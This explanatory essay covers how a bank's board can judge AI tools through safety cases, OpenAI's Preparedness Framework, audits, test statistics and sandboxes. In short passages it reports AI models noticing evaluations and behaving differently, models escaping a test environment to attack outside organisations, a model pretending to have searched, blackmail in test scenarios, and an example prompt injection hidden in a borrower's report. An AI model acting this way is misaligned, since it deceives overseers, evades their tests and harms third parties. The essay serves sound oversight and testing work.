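AI developers have to justify their models for a far wider range of uses, and some of them look to the safety case, a type of report common in other dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes an orderly argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly requires the argument to be defensible, meaning that it can withstand criticism.

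A safety case has to explain how the evidence supports its conclusion, which a feasibility report can leave out. For the memo tool, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to draft memos that an officer will check. That could depend on three further claims: that serious errors affect at most 2 per cent of drafts, that officers catch most of them, and that the tool can't act on a loan by itself. The tool's permissions prove the third claim and the planted errors give some support to the second, but the test of 500 memos doesn't yet establish the 2 per cent limit. A director can find this gap without knowing how a language model works. The argument applies only to the stated use, so the bank would need a new one before connecting the tool to its loan-booking system.

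OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides a similar argument between two documents. It covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Staff set indicative thresholds for automated tests in advance, run the tests, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, for example by outside experts.

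A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and the limitations of the information. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it, whereas at the bank the committee itself decides.

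OpenAI publishes a summary of the outcome. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

The framework was unfinished for the next level, Critical. OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be enough, so it was supposed to halt further development until it had. By August 2026 the company suspected that its Astra model had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra and announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra*. The threshold triggered a pause, as it should,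 but OpenAI then had to settle the conditions for continuing midway through developing the model.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the 2025 version as clearer than its predecessor but finds it "underspecified". Its main complaint is that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a required level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken that promise. The bank's tool can fail its test because the test sets a specific figure, 2 per cent. Nobody can measure the frequency of catastrophes by running 500 cases, but OpenAI could still commit to a figure for each safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter must block.

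The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. The equivalent for a bank would be raising its limit for serious errors in memos because a competitor's memos are worse.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Approval would then come well before release, at a stage when a model can already do damage inside the company. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft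 or nuclear plants, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

### Can a board judge what it approves?

Most directors can't tell a good evaluation of a language model from a bad one. The people who write the report have often spent a year on the tool and promised savings from it. The board may well approve whatever they submit.

Events at OpenAI lend the suspicion some support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI's framework already allowed any employee to raise concerns and gave a board committee oversight. Neither provision helps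 much if a warning goes no further than the managers responsible for the release date.

One remedy is to have people who did not build the tool challenge it. At a bank, independent validators repeat and extend the developers' tests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also have them check that the live system behaves like the tested one, that the required controls exist, and that the monitoring plan is concrete. OpenAI's September guidelines go further for training runs. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent report, and that the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each has a veto. OpenAI is still putting these rules into practice, and everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model.

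A dissent report would be useful at a bank too, because directors can judge a disagreement more easily than they can judge a model. If a validator writes that 500 memos are too few and the project team replies only that the vendor has an excellent reputation, a director can see who has the better argument without knowing statistics.

Fixing thresholds before testing also protects the board. Otherwise, the bank could have described 1.2 per cent as low, or proposed a limit of 3 per cent after seeing the result. Even with a fixed limit, the project team could change the outcome by reclassifying errors. If it counted three of the six serious errors as minor, the upper limit of the estimated error rate would drop to about 1.7 per cent and the tool would pass. So the bank must also write down in advance what counts as serious, how many memos it will test and how certain the result must be, and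 somebody outside the team should classify the errors. The committee could still choose a careless limit, but the minutes would show who chose it and when.

Internal auditors are meant to check whether people follow these rules. They are independent of the managers whose work they examine, and they report directly to the board. Listed companies and banks normally have them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that developers of the most advanced models commission this kind of assurance for their governance as a whole. These companies mostly pay outsiders to test particular capabilities or certify their security.

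Gomez and colleagues propose audits at three levels. Auditors of the model would check whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attacks. Auditors of the surrounding system would examine access controls, monitoring and incident response. Auditors of governance would check whether the right people made decisions with the right information, and whether anybody overrode a safety sign-off. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss technical failures. In their example, the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had not patched.

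They favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. An internal team knows the company and can see its confidential information, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but the developer would have to share highly sensitive information with it or restrict what it can examine. A mixed team can leave the most sensitive material to the permanent auditors. Staff who move into audit from a technical team should wait before examining controls they helped design.

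Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance and stable systems but is too slow for models, because developers bring out a major release about every 110 days. They would audit the riskiest areas every three or six months after a serious incident and add continuous automated checks. These recommendations are judgements based on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and no developer has tested the whole design.

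For sudden problems, they suggest a rapid review that gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. The bank might use one if the vendor changed the model without notice. The tool would draft about 7,700 more memos in eight weeks, so the head of business lending would have to suspend it before the auditors begin.

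## What can testing before release establish?

The evidence in a feasibility report comes mostly from tests. A failed test proves that the model can fail in that way. Passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because its value depends on how many cases the testers tried, how closely those cases resembled real use, and whether the model detected that it was being tested.

### Four kinds of test

Developers publish the results of many kinds of tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covers honesty, safeguards, sabotage and awareness of testing, as well as useful skills such as programming. Most of the tests that matter for approval measure accuracy, dangerous capabilities, the tendency to misbehave, or resistance to misuse.

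Accuracy tests, such as the bank's test of 500 memos, measure how often the model does a job correctly. The bank can use its results to estimate the error rate on similar loans, but they don't show what would happen if a borrower tried to trick the tool.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. Success at a task shows that the model has the capability, but a model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Developers often run these tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.

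A model may be able to deceive people but almost never do so. Testers therefore also measure its tendency to misbehave when nobody asks it to, for example by giving it a chance to conceal its own mistake. A good result is evidence that the model behaves well in the situations tested, and perhaps in similar ones.

Testers measure resistance to misuse by attacking the model themselves. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, a borrower could hide a sentence in its annual report that instructs the model not to mention a breached loan condition. If all the testers' attacks fail, the bank knows only that those testers failed in the time they had. A real attacker may have more time and a strong reason to keep trying.

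A good result on one kind of test doesn't predict a good result on another. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model resisted prompt injection better than any of its earlier models on an external test, but scored slightly worse than one of its Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour. The bank can test accuracy and resistance to prompt injection itself, but it will mostly have to rely on the developer for results on dangerous capabilities and the tendency to misbehave.

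### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each use with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent, representative tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

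A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a model that only just met that standard would still fail about once a day at the same level of use.

When software can recognise a failure, a developer may be able to run millions of tests, but a person has to check the bank's memos. To show that fewer than one memo in 10,000 contains a serious error, the bank would need to check 30,000 and find no serious errors. At an hour each, this would cost $2.1 million, nearly as much as the tool saves in a year compared with writing memos by hand. If one of them did contain a serious error, the bank would have to check about 47,000 in total and find no others.

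### Why tests count for less than their number

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent and represent real use. Few sets of tests meet either condition.

Writing twenty variants of one case takes less work than finding twenty separate cases, but the variants provide less evidence because failures on similar cases tend to occur together. If the cases come in groups of m, and r measures how strongly failures within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), then n cases provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent cases. Suppose the bank's 500 memos covered only 25 borrowers, with 20 memos each, and r was 0.2. They would provide about as much evidence as 104 independent memos. A clean result would then put the error rate below 2.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if all 500 memos were independent.

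In live use, one request can also affect later ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed their results back to the model. A wrong revenue figure in a loan officer's first request may therefore affect every later answer in the same conversation.

Whether a test is representative can depend on details as small as the wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When one model gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. Harmless-looking changes of wording sometimes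 raised or lowered the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. The figures would differ for the largest models, but a test that tries each request once, in one wording, can miss such answers whatever the model's size. Attackers can exploit this because they choose the wording and can ask repeatedly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Nobody can run billions of tests before release, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from the pattern of less rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes several hundred requests that the model handles safely and estimates the probability that each would produce the harmful behaviour if asked again. This probability may be one in a million, but it is seldom exactly zero. The paper then ranks the requests and examines how fast the probability rises among the riskiest.

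For example, the riskiest 1 in 100 requests might reach a 10^−8 probability of producing the harmful behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 a probability of 10^−4, which halves the exponent. If the exponent halves again with each tenfold step, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 requests will reach 10^−2, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 will reach 10^−1. From a thousand requests that all looked safe, one would then predict that a service with 100,000 requests will receive one that produces the harmful behaviour about one time in ten. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line through the ten riskiest requests, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of once-a-century floods.

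A test of the method on Anthropic's models used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

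The forecasts rely on the strong assumptions that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Ten requests determine the whole line, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly, so they missed other ways of giving the same information. They never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test. The bank would need only a hundredfold forecast, from 500 test memos to 50,000 a year, but a developer with billions of requests a day would have to extend the line much further than anyone has checked.

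Angell and colleagues later made rare failures easier to measure by altering a model's internal signals so that it misbehaved more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

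In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a failure using only the model's answers. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, make small changes to them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and half of the prompts left after three rounds cause the failure, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. They applied this method to answers that are far too long or repeat themselves. Their prompts are artificial, so they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes training the model so that a small set of tasks better predicts its worst failures on a larger set.

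In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real past ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. They then count how often the new model misbehaves. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

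But one forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. It also can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so the methods for rare failures are still needed alongside it. A bank could copy the basic idea cheaply by running each new version of its memo tool on last month's real requests.

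### A model's best and its dependable performance

Most published scores show how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models succeed every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

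The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right, but passed only 86 per cent of the groups on average, because passing a group meant being right every time. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on groups. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on groups.

Some of this is arithmetic. A model that is right 97.8 per cent of the time, independently on each try, would get sixteen in a row only 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had that score on single tries, got all sixteen right 92.4 per cent of the time because it tended to fail on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. One try exposes a consistent error, but an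 intermittent one may not show up until the model is live. The bank should therefore run at least some of its test memos several times, without counting the repeats as new cases.

Kelly and colleagues also found that different companies' models often fail the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but few failed the other three. If the bank used a second model to check the first one's memos, the second might therefore miss the first one's errors.

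Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these scores are not error rates for everyday work. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result probably matters more for a bank whose tool reads scanned accounts than for one whose tool receives the figures as text.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested, and it becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras will have a clean record. More tests don't help if the model recognises them too, because the results show only how it behaves when it believes somebody is checking.

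In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit extreme acts such as blackmail. Anthropic explained that the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so it didn't trust the model's behaviour there to be representative (Willison, 2025).

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise tests by asking GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name were clues that a record came from a test. The model also reasoned about human oversight of it in 62 to 76 per cent of cases when tested for its tendency to misbehave, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use.

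A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour much. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal signals largely distinguished tests from real use. The reported effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. This is reassuring about one model, but tests may become less informative if later models behave differently when they recognise them.

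Replaying real conversations also helps here, because GPT-5.2 classed only about 5 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as in real use. The bank's 500 test memos have a similar advantage because they come from real past loans with untidy accounts.

### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If a test of dangerous capabilities is saturated, the developer can no longer use it to show that a model is below a limit. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns, a version without the usual refusals scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Harder tests take time to build. METR,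 an organisation that evaluates advanced models, originally measured them mostly on tasks that took skilled people eight hours or less. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that rapid progress made new tasks necessary.

Weak elicitation is the opposite problem. The testers fail to bring out what the model can do, so it looks less capable than it is. Allowing the model too little reasoning can be enough to cause this. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 per cent of the question groups at its low reasoning setting and 68 per cent at its highest.

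Sometimes testers don't reach the model they mean to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards interfered with outside tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead, which they could count as a failure or pass to the older model. A low score could therefore reflect the safeguards or the older model. Such a score may be more relevant to a customer who will use the model with the same safeguards, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do without them.

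The bank should test accuracy with exactly the settings, instructions and filters that its officers will have. To test for dangerous capabilities, the developer instead needs to give the model the best instructions and ample time, and make sure it does not refuse.

### What testing finds and what it misses

Testing works best on failures that are frequent, that testers know to look for, and that recur under the same conditions. If 2 per cent of memos leave out a breached loan condition, a test of 500 will contain about ten such memos, and the bank can rerun those cases after each attempted fix.

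Testers can sometimes find a new kind of failure too, if it is common enough. GPT-5.1 had been using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. Its frequency was evidently harder to predict. Their worst forecast was that it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, when the real figure was 35.2.

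Rare failures are the hardest to find, for the arithmetic reasons given above, but failures that depend on context can be quite common and still be hidden by an average. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution by asking it 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The receptionist averaged 23.15 points out of 24, but its scores differed between languages on 14 of the 27 questions, in one case by nine points. The pilot was small, but an institution that tested only in English, or looked only at the average, would have missed these differences.

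Testing before release can't find failures that later changes cause. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor, partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions. The bank may change its instructions just as often. Each time, it can rerun its old test memos within a day or so, but it will find only the kinds of error it knew about when it chose them.

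## What do sandboxes add to testing?

A test of 500 memos shows how the model writes, but little about how it would use an e-mail account or the loan-booking system, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Sandboxes let people observe this kind of work while limiting the damage the model can do.

A technical sandbox isolates the model but gives the bank no legal protection. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product, usually with some protection from penalties, and may involve real customers and real money. The shared name makes the two easy to confuse, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) notes that a growing number of European projects of both kinds carry the label "AI sandbox".

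### Isolating the model

Suppose the bank wants to turn its memo tool into an agent that e-mails borrowers for missing accounts and enters approved loans in the booking system. Its engineers first run the agent on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that they can erase after each trial. They load the machine with copies of old loan files, with the names and account numbers changed.

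Simulated tools replace the real ones. When the agent sends an e-mail, a dummy mail server stores the message, confirms that it was sent and returns a prepared reply. A dummy booking system records loans in a ledger that nobody else uses. The agent can therefore handle a loan from start to finish, and the engineers can check every entry. If a borrower's annual report contains a hidden instruction to forward another client's accounts, and the agent follows it, the engineers will find the message on the dummy server and the attacker will receive nothing.

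Limited credentials and a restricted network protect the bank if the simulation has a gap. The agent gets only passwords and digital keys that work on the dummy systems and expire when the trial ends. The engineers also block all network traffic except the few connections the trial needs. A licensed model usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the bank has to leave a connection to them open. One wrong setting can turn a trial into a real incident, as happened in 2026 when some of Anthropic's evaluations acted on real websites.

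Isolation also makes the trial less realistic. Dummy systems respond immediately, never close for maintenance and contain no half-finished entries from staff. An agent that works well there may fail with the real booking system, and the lack of such flaws may help a model recognise that it is in a test. The engineers can make the simulation more realistic by adding faults from last year's outages. They can also give the agent read-only access to live records, but then they must keep outgoing e-mail simulated so that the agent can't leak real data through it.

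### From shadow running to full release

In shadow running, the new system receives real requests alongside the existing process, but nobody acts on its answers. At the bank, officers would keep writing memos by hand for a month while the tool drafted its own for the same loans, about 4,200 in all. Software could compare the figures in every pair of memos. People could read 1,500 of the drafts, giving the bank the larger test that the feasibility report recommended. The bank would give up a month of savings, nearly $300,000 of officers' time, but no borrower's loan would depend on an unproven draft.

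A shadow run can't show whether officers would stop opening the accounts once they had the drafts, because officers never see the drafts during the run. Shadow runs also suit agents less well than drafting tools. If the shadow agent decides to ask a borrower for missing accounts, nobody sends the e-mail, so no reply arrives. The engineers then have to invent the borrower's answer, which makes the rest of the trial a simulation again.

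The next step is to let the system handle a small share of real work, which engineers call a canary release after the birds that miners once carried to detect gas. The rest of the work goes through the old process and serves as a comparison. Consider an AI service with a million uses a day, whose operator sends 1 per cent of them to a new version for a week. That makes 70,000 uses. If the new version has a fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 uses, the probability that no failure occurs during the week is

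(1 − 1/100,000)^70,000 ≈ e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.50

The fault therefore has about an even chance of appearing during the week. If the operator's checks catch only half of such failures, the chance of detecting one in that time falls to about 30 per cent. After full release, the fault would cause about ten failures a day.

The operator would need about 300,000 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. It could collect them in 30 days at 1 per cent of traffic or in three days at 10 per cent. Either trial would produce about three failures on average, but the slower one would give the operator more time to react to the first.

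A canary release limits the harm from a fault even when it fails to reveal it. During that week, the fault would cause 0.7 failures on average, compared with 70 if everyone had received the new version. The method is best at catching common faults that earlier tests missed. A fault that affects one use in 1,000 would cause about 70 failures during the week-long canary release, and some of those users would probably complain.

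A share of 1 per cent makes sense only for a very large service. The bank drafts fewer than 1,000 memos a week, so 1 per cent would be about ten a week. With a tenth of its officers using the tool, it would need nearly four months to collect 1,500 memos. It should choose these officers at random, since volunteers may be more careful or more enthusiastic than their colleagues. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to expand or end the trial.

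Returning to the old process prevents further errors but doesn't undo a loan refusal. The bank should therefore wait until last to let the agent take the actions that are hardest to reverse. The agent might first draft e-mails for an officer to send, then send them itself, and only much later enter loans in the booking system.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

A firm may hesitate to try an AI product on real customers because it isn't sure how the law applies, and the regulator may not know how the product behaves. A regulatory sandbox lets them work out both questions on a small scale. The EU's AI Act sets out its version in some detail.

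The first step is admission to the sandbox, for which *Article 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to write common rules. Selection criteria must be transparent and fair, applicants must get a decision within three months, and small firms generally take part free of charge. Providers may apply together with deployers, so the bank and its software vendor could apply jointly.

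The firm and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the aims, conditions, methods and timetable. If the bank wanted to use its tool on loans to sole traders, a use that can count as high-risk, the plan might allow 200 applications over six months and require a second officer to reconsider every refusal. Before any test in real conditions, the two sides must agree on safeguards for the people affected.

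Sandboxes give participants only limited legal protection. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the amended law, authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. But the participant remains liable for damage to others, so a trader who suffers a loss can still sue. The authority can also suspend the trial, permanently if necessary, if there is no way to reduce a serious risk enough.

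Some laws contain experimentation clauses, which temporarily suspend legal requirements so that a trial can take place, according to a report by ZEVEDI (2026) on a German pilot project. Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may sometimes grant temporary relief from duties such as documentation or logging. Relief from logging would do more harm than good, since the logs are the main evidence that a trial produces.

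At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, what resulted and what both sides learned. Other authorities must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment. Credit-scoring providers benefit less than most because they carry out that assessment themselves.

Regulators are supposed to learn from the trials too. National authorities must publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, on incidents, lessons and possible changes to the rules. An individual exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, so the public could learn that a credit tool failed in a sandbox without learning which tool it was.

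### From British fintech to AI

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. It let firms test new financial products under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. By the early 2020s, more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea, according to Buscemi and colleagues. In 2025 the FCA added two schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and data for early experiments, while AI Live Testing supports firms that are ready to try a system in real markets.

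The People's Bank of China began its FinTech Innovation Regulatory Pilot in Beijing in December 2019. Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector*, finds that the Chinese scheme controls risk mainly by restricting who can join. Technology companies typically had to join with a licensed institution, whereas early British and Singaporean schemes let start-ups apply alone. Nearly half of the first projects were joint applications. This arrangement gives responsibility to an institution that could lose its licence, but it excludes start-ups that can't find a partner bank. Some regions have reportedly begun to let technology companies apply alone.

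Hong Kong built its scheme around generative AI in banking. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, provides guidance and access to a supercomputing centre. In August 2026, HKMA and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions announced the first participants in a larger scheme, who will focus on AI agents. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* lists customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims among the processes that participants will test.

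Most of the EU has moved more slowly. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites figures from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern showing that in August 2025 only Spain had an AI sandbox running, five countries were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the main challenges. The detailed EU rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on them.

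The EU has moved the deadline for each member state to have a sandbox running, alone or with other states, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to decide on applications, its first participants will have one month to prepare for those duties.

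On 4 December 2026 EU governments also agreed on a recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles cover liability, exit plans, procedures for stopping harmful trials and guidance on evaluating the results. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

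### What the trials have produced

| Scheme | Applications | Admitted | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, from April 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 12 high-risk systems | 11 systems finished; authorities published compliance guides |
| Hong Kong, first cohort, 2025 | More than 40 | 15 uses at 10 banks | Time savings; technical guidance for all banks |
| Hong Kong, second cohort | More than 60 | 27 uses at 20 banks | Trials began in early 2026 |
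| Hong Kong, Sandbox++ | Nearly 100 | 36 uses at 30 financial institutions | Trials planned for late 2026 |

Spain's sandbox resembled a compliance course more than a live experiment. Participants received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems before having their compliance checked, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published guides based on this work. These may be more useful than the trials themselves, since any provider of a high-risk system can read them.

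The figures from the first cohort of Hong Kong's sandbox mostly measure speed. Banks prepared reports of suspicious transactions 30 to 80 per cent faster and risk assessment reports 60 per cent faster, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. Processing a document took about five minutes instead of a day. These time savings could justify buying the tools, but a bank also needs to know how many of the faster reports were wrong.

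HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) reports that banks masked personal details, replaced account numbers with random codes or generated artificial customer data. They typically kept about a tenth of their data for a final test on cases the model had never seen. Preparing the data often took at least as much time and money as adapting the model, so the bank should include that time and money in its feasibility report. Masking and artificial data protect customers, but artificial records may lack the unusual cases that cause trouble in real files.

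The second cohort came closer to testing safety. According to Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, some participants used AI to check other AI systems' output, and others simulated sophisticated fraud to test a bank's defences. Automatic checks could let a bank examine every memo instead of a sample, but they would still miss some errors because different companies' models often fail on the same cases.

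### Do sandboxes make AI safer?

There is better evidence that sandboxes increase investment than that they improve safety. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that regulatory sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. Even the link with investment is hard to interpret, because regulators tend to admit promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway. More investment and an earlier launch could also bring a faulty product to more people sooner.

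The best sign that sandboxes improve safety is that participants find and fix particular faults. HKMA reports that banks used trials to identify and verify several practical ways to reduce invented facts. This is useful, but customers may encounter errors that did not appear in the trials.

A stronger study would compare products after launch. Regulators could count complaints and serious errors for products they admitted to a sandbox and for similar ones they narrowly rejected. Hong Kong turned down about 60 proposals in its latest round, and some of those firms will probably launch anyway, so a comparison group may exist if somebody tracks it.

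Small numbers would still limit what such a study could establish. Suppose none of the 11 systems that finished the Spanish programme caused a serious incident in its first year. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true incident rate for systems of that kind could still be as high as 24 per cent a year. Regulators would have to pool results from many countries to detect a moderate improvement.

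### Selection, capture and endorsement

Sandbox results are hard to generalise because of how regulators choose participants. The HKMA selected its first participants based on novelty, technical complexity, expected contribution to the industry, and fair use of the shared computing power. A memo tool that fifty banks already use would do poorly on novelty, although an error in it could affect far more borrowers than an error in an experimental chatbot. Regulators could reserve some places for ordinary, widely used products and fill them by lot.

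A sandbox's small scale matters less if the regulator shares what it learns. A dozen systems are too few to estimate a failure rate, but one trial can settle an unclear legal question for everyone. The HKMA sent the lessons from its first cohort to all the banks it supervises, including those that had not taken part (HKMA, 2025). The European Commission's draft rules also call for outcomes to be shared widely.

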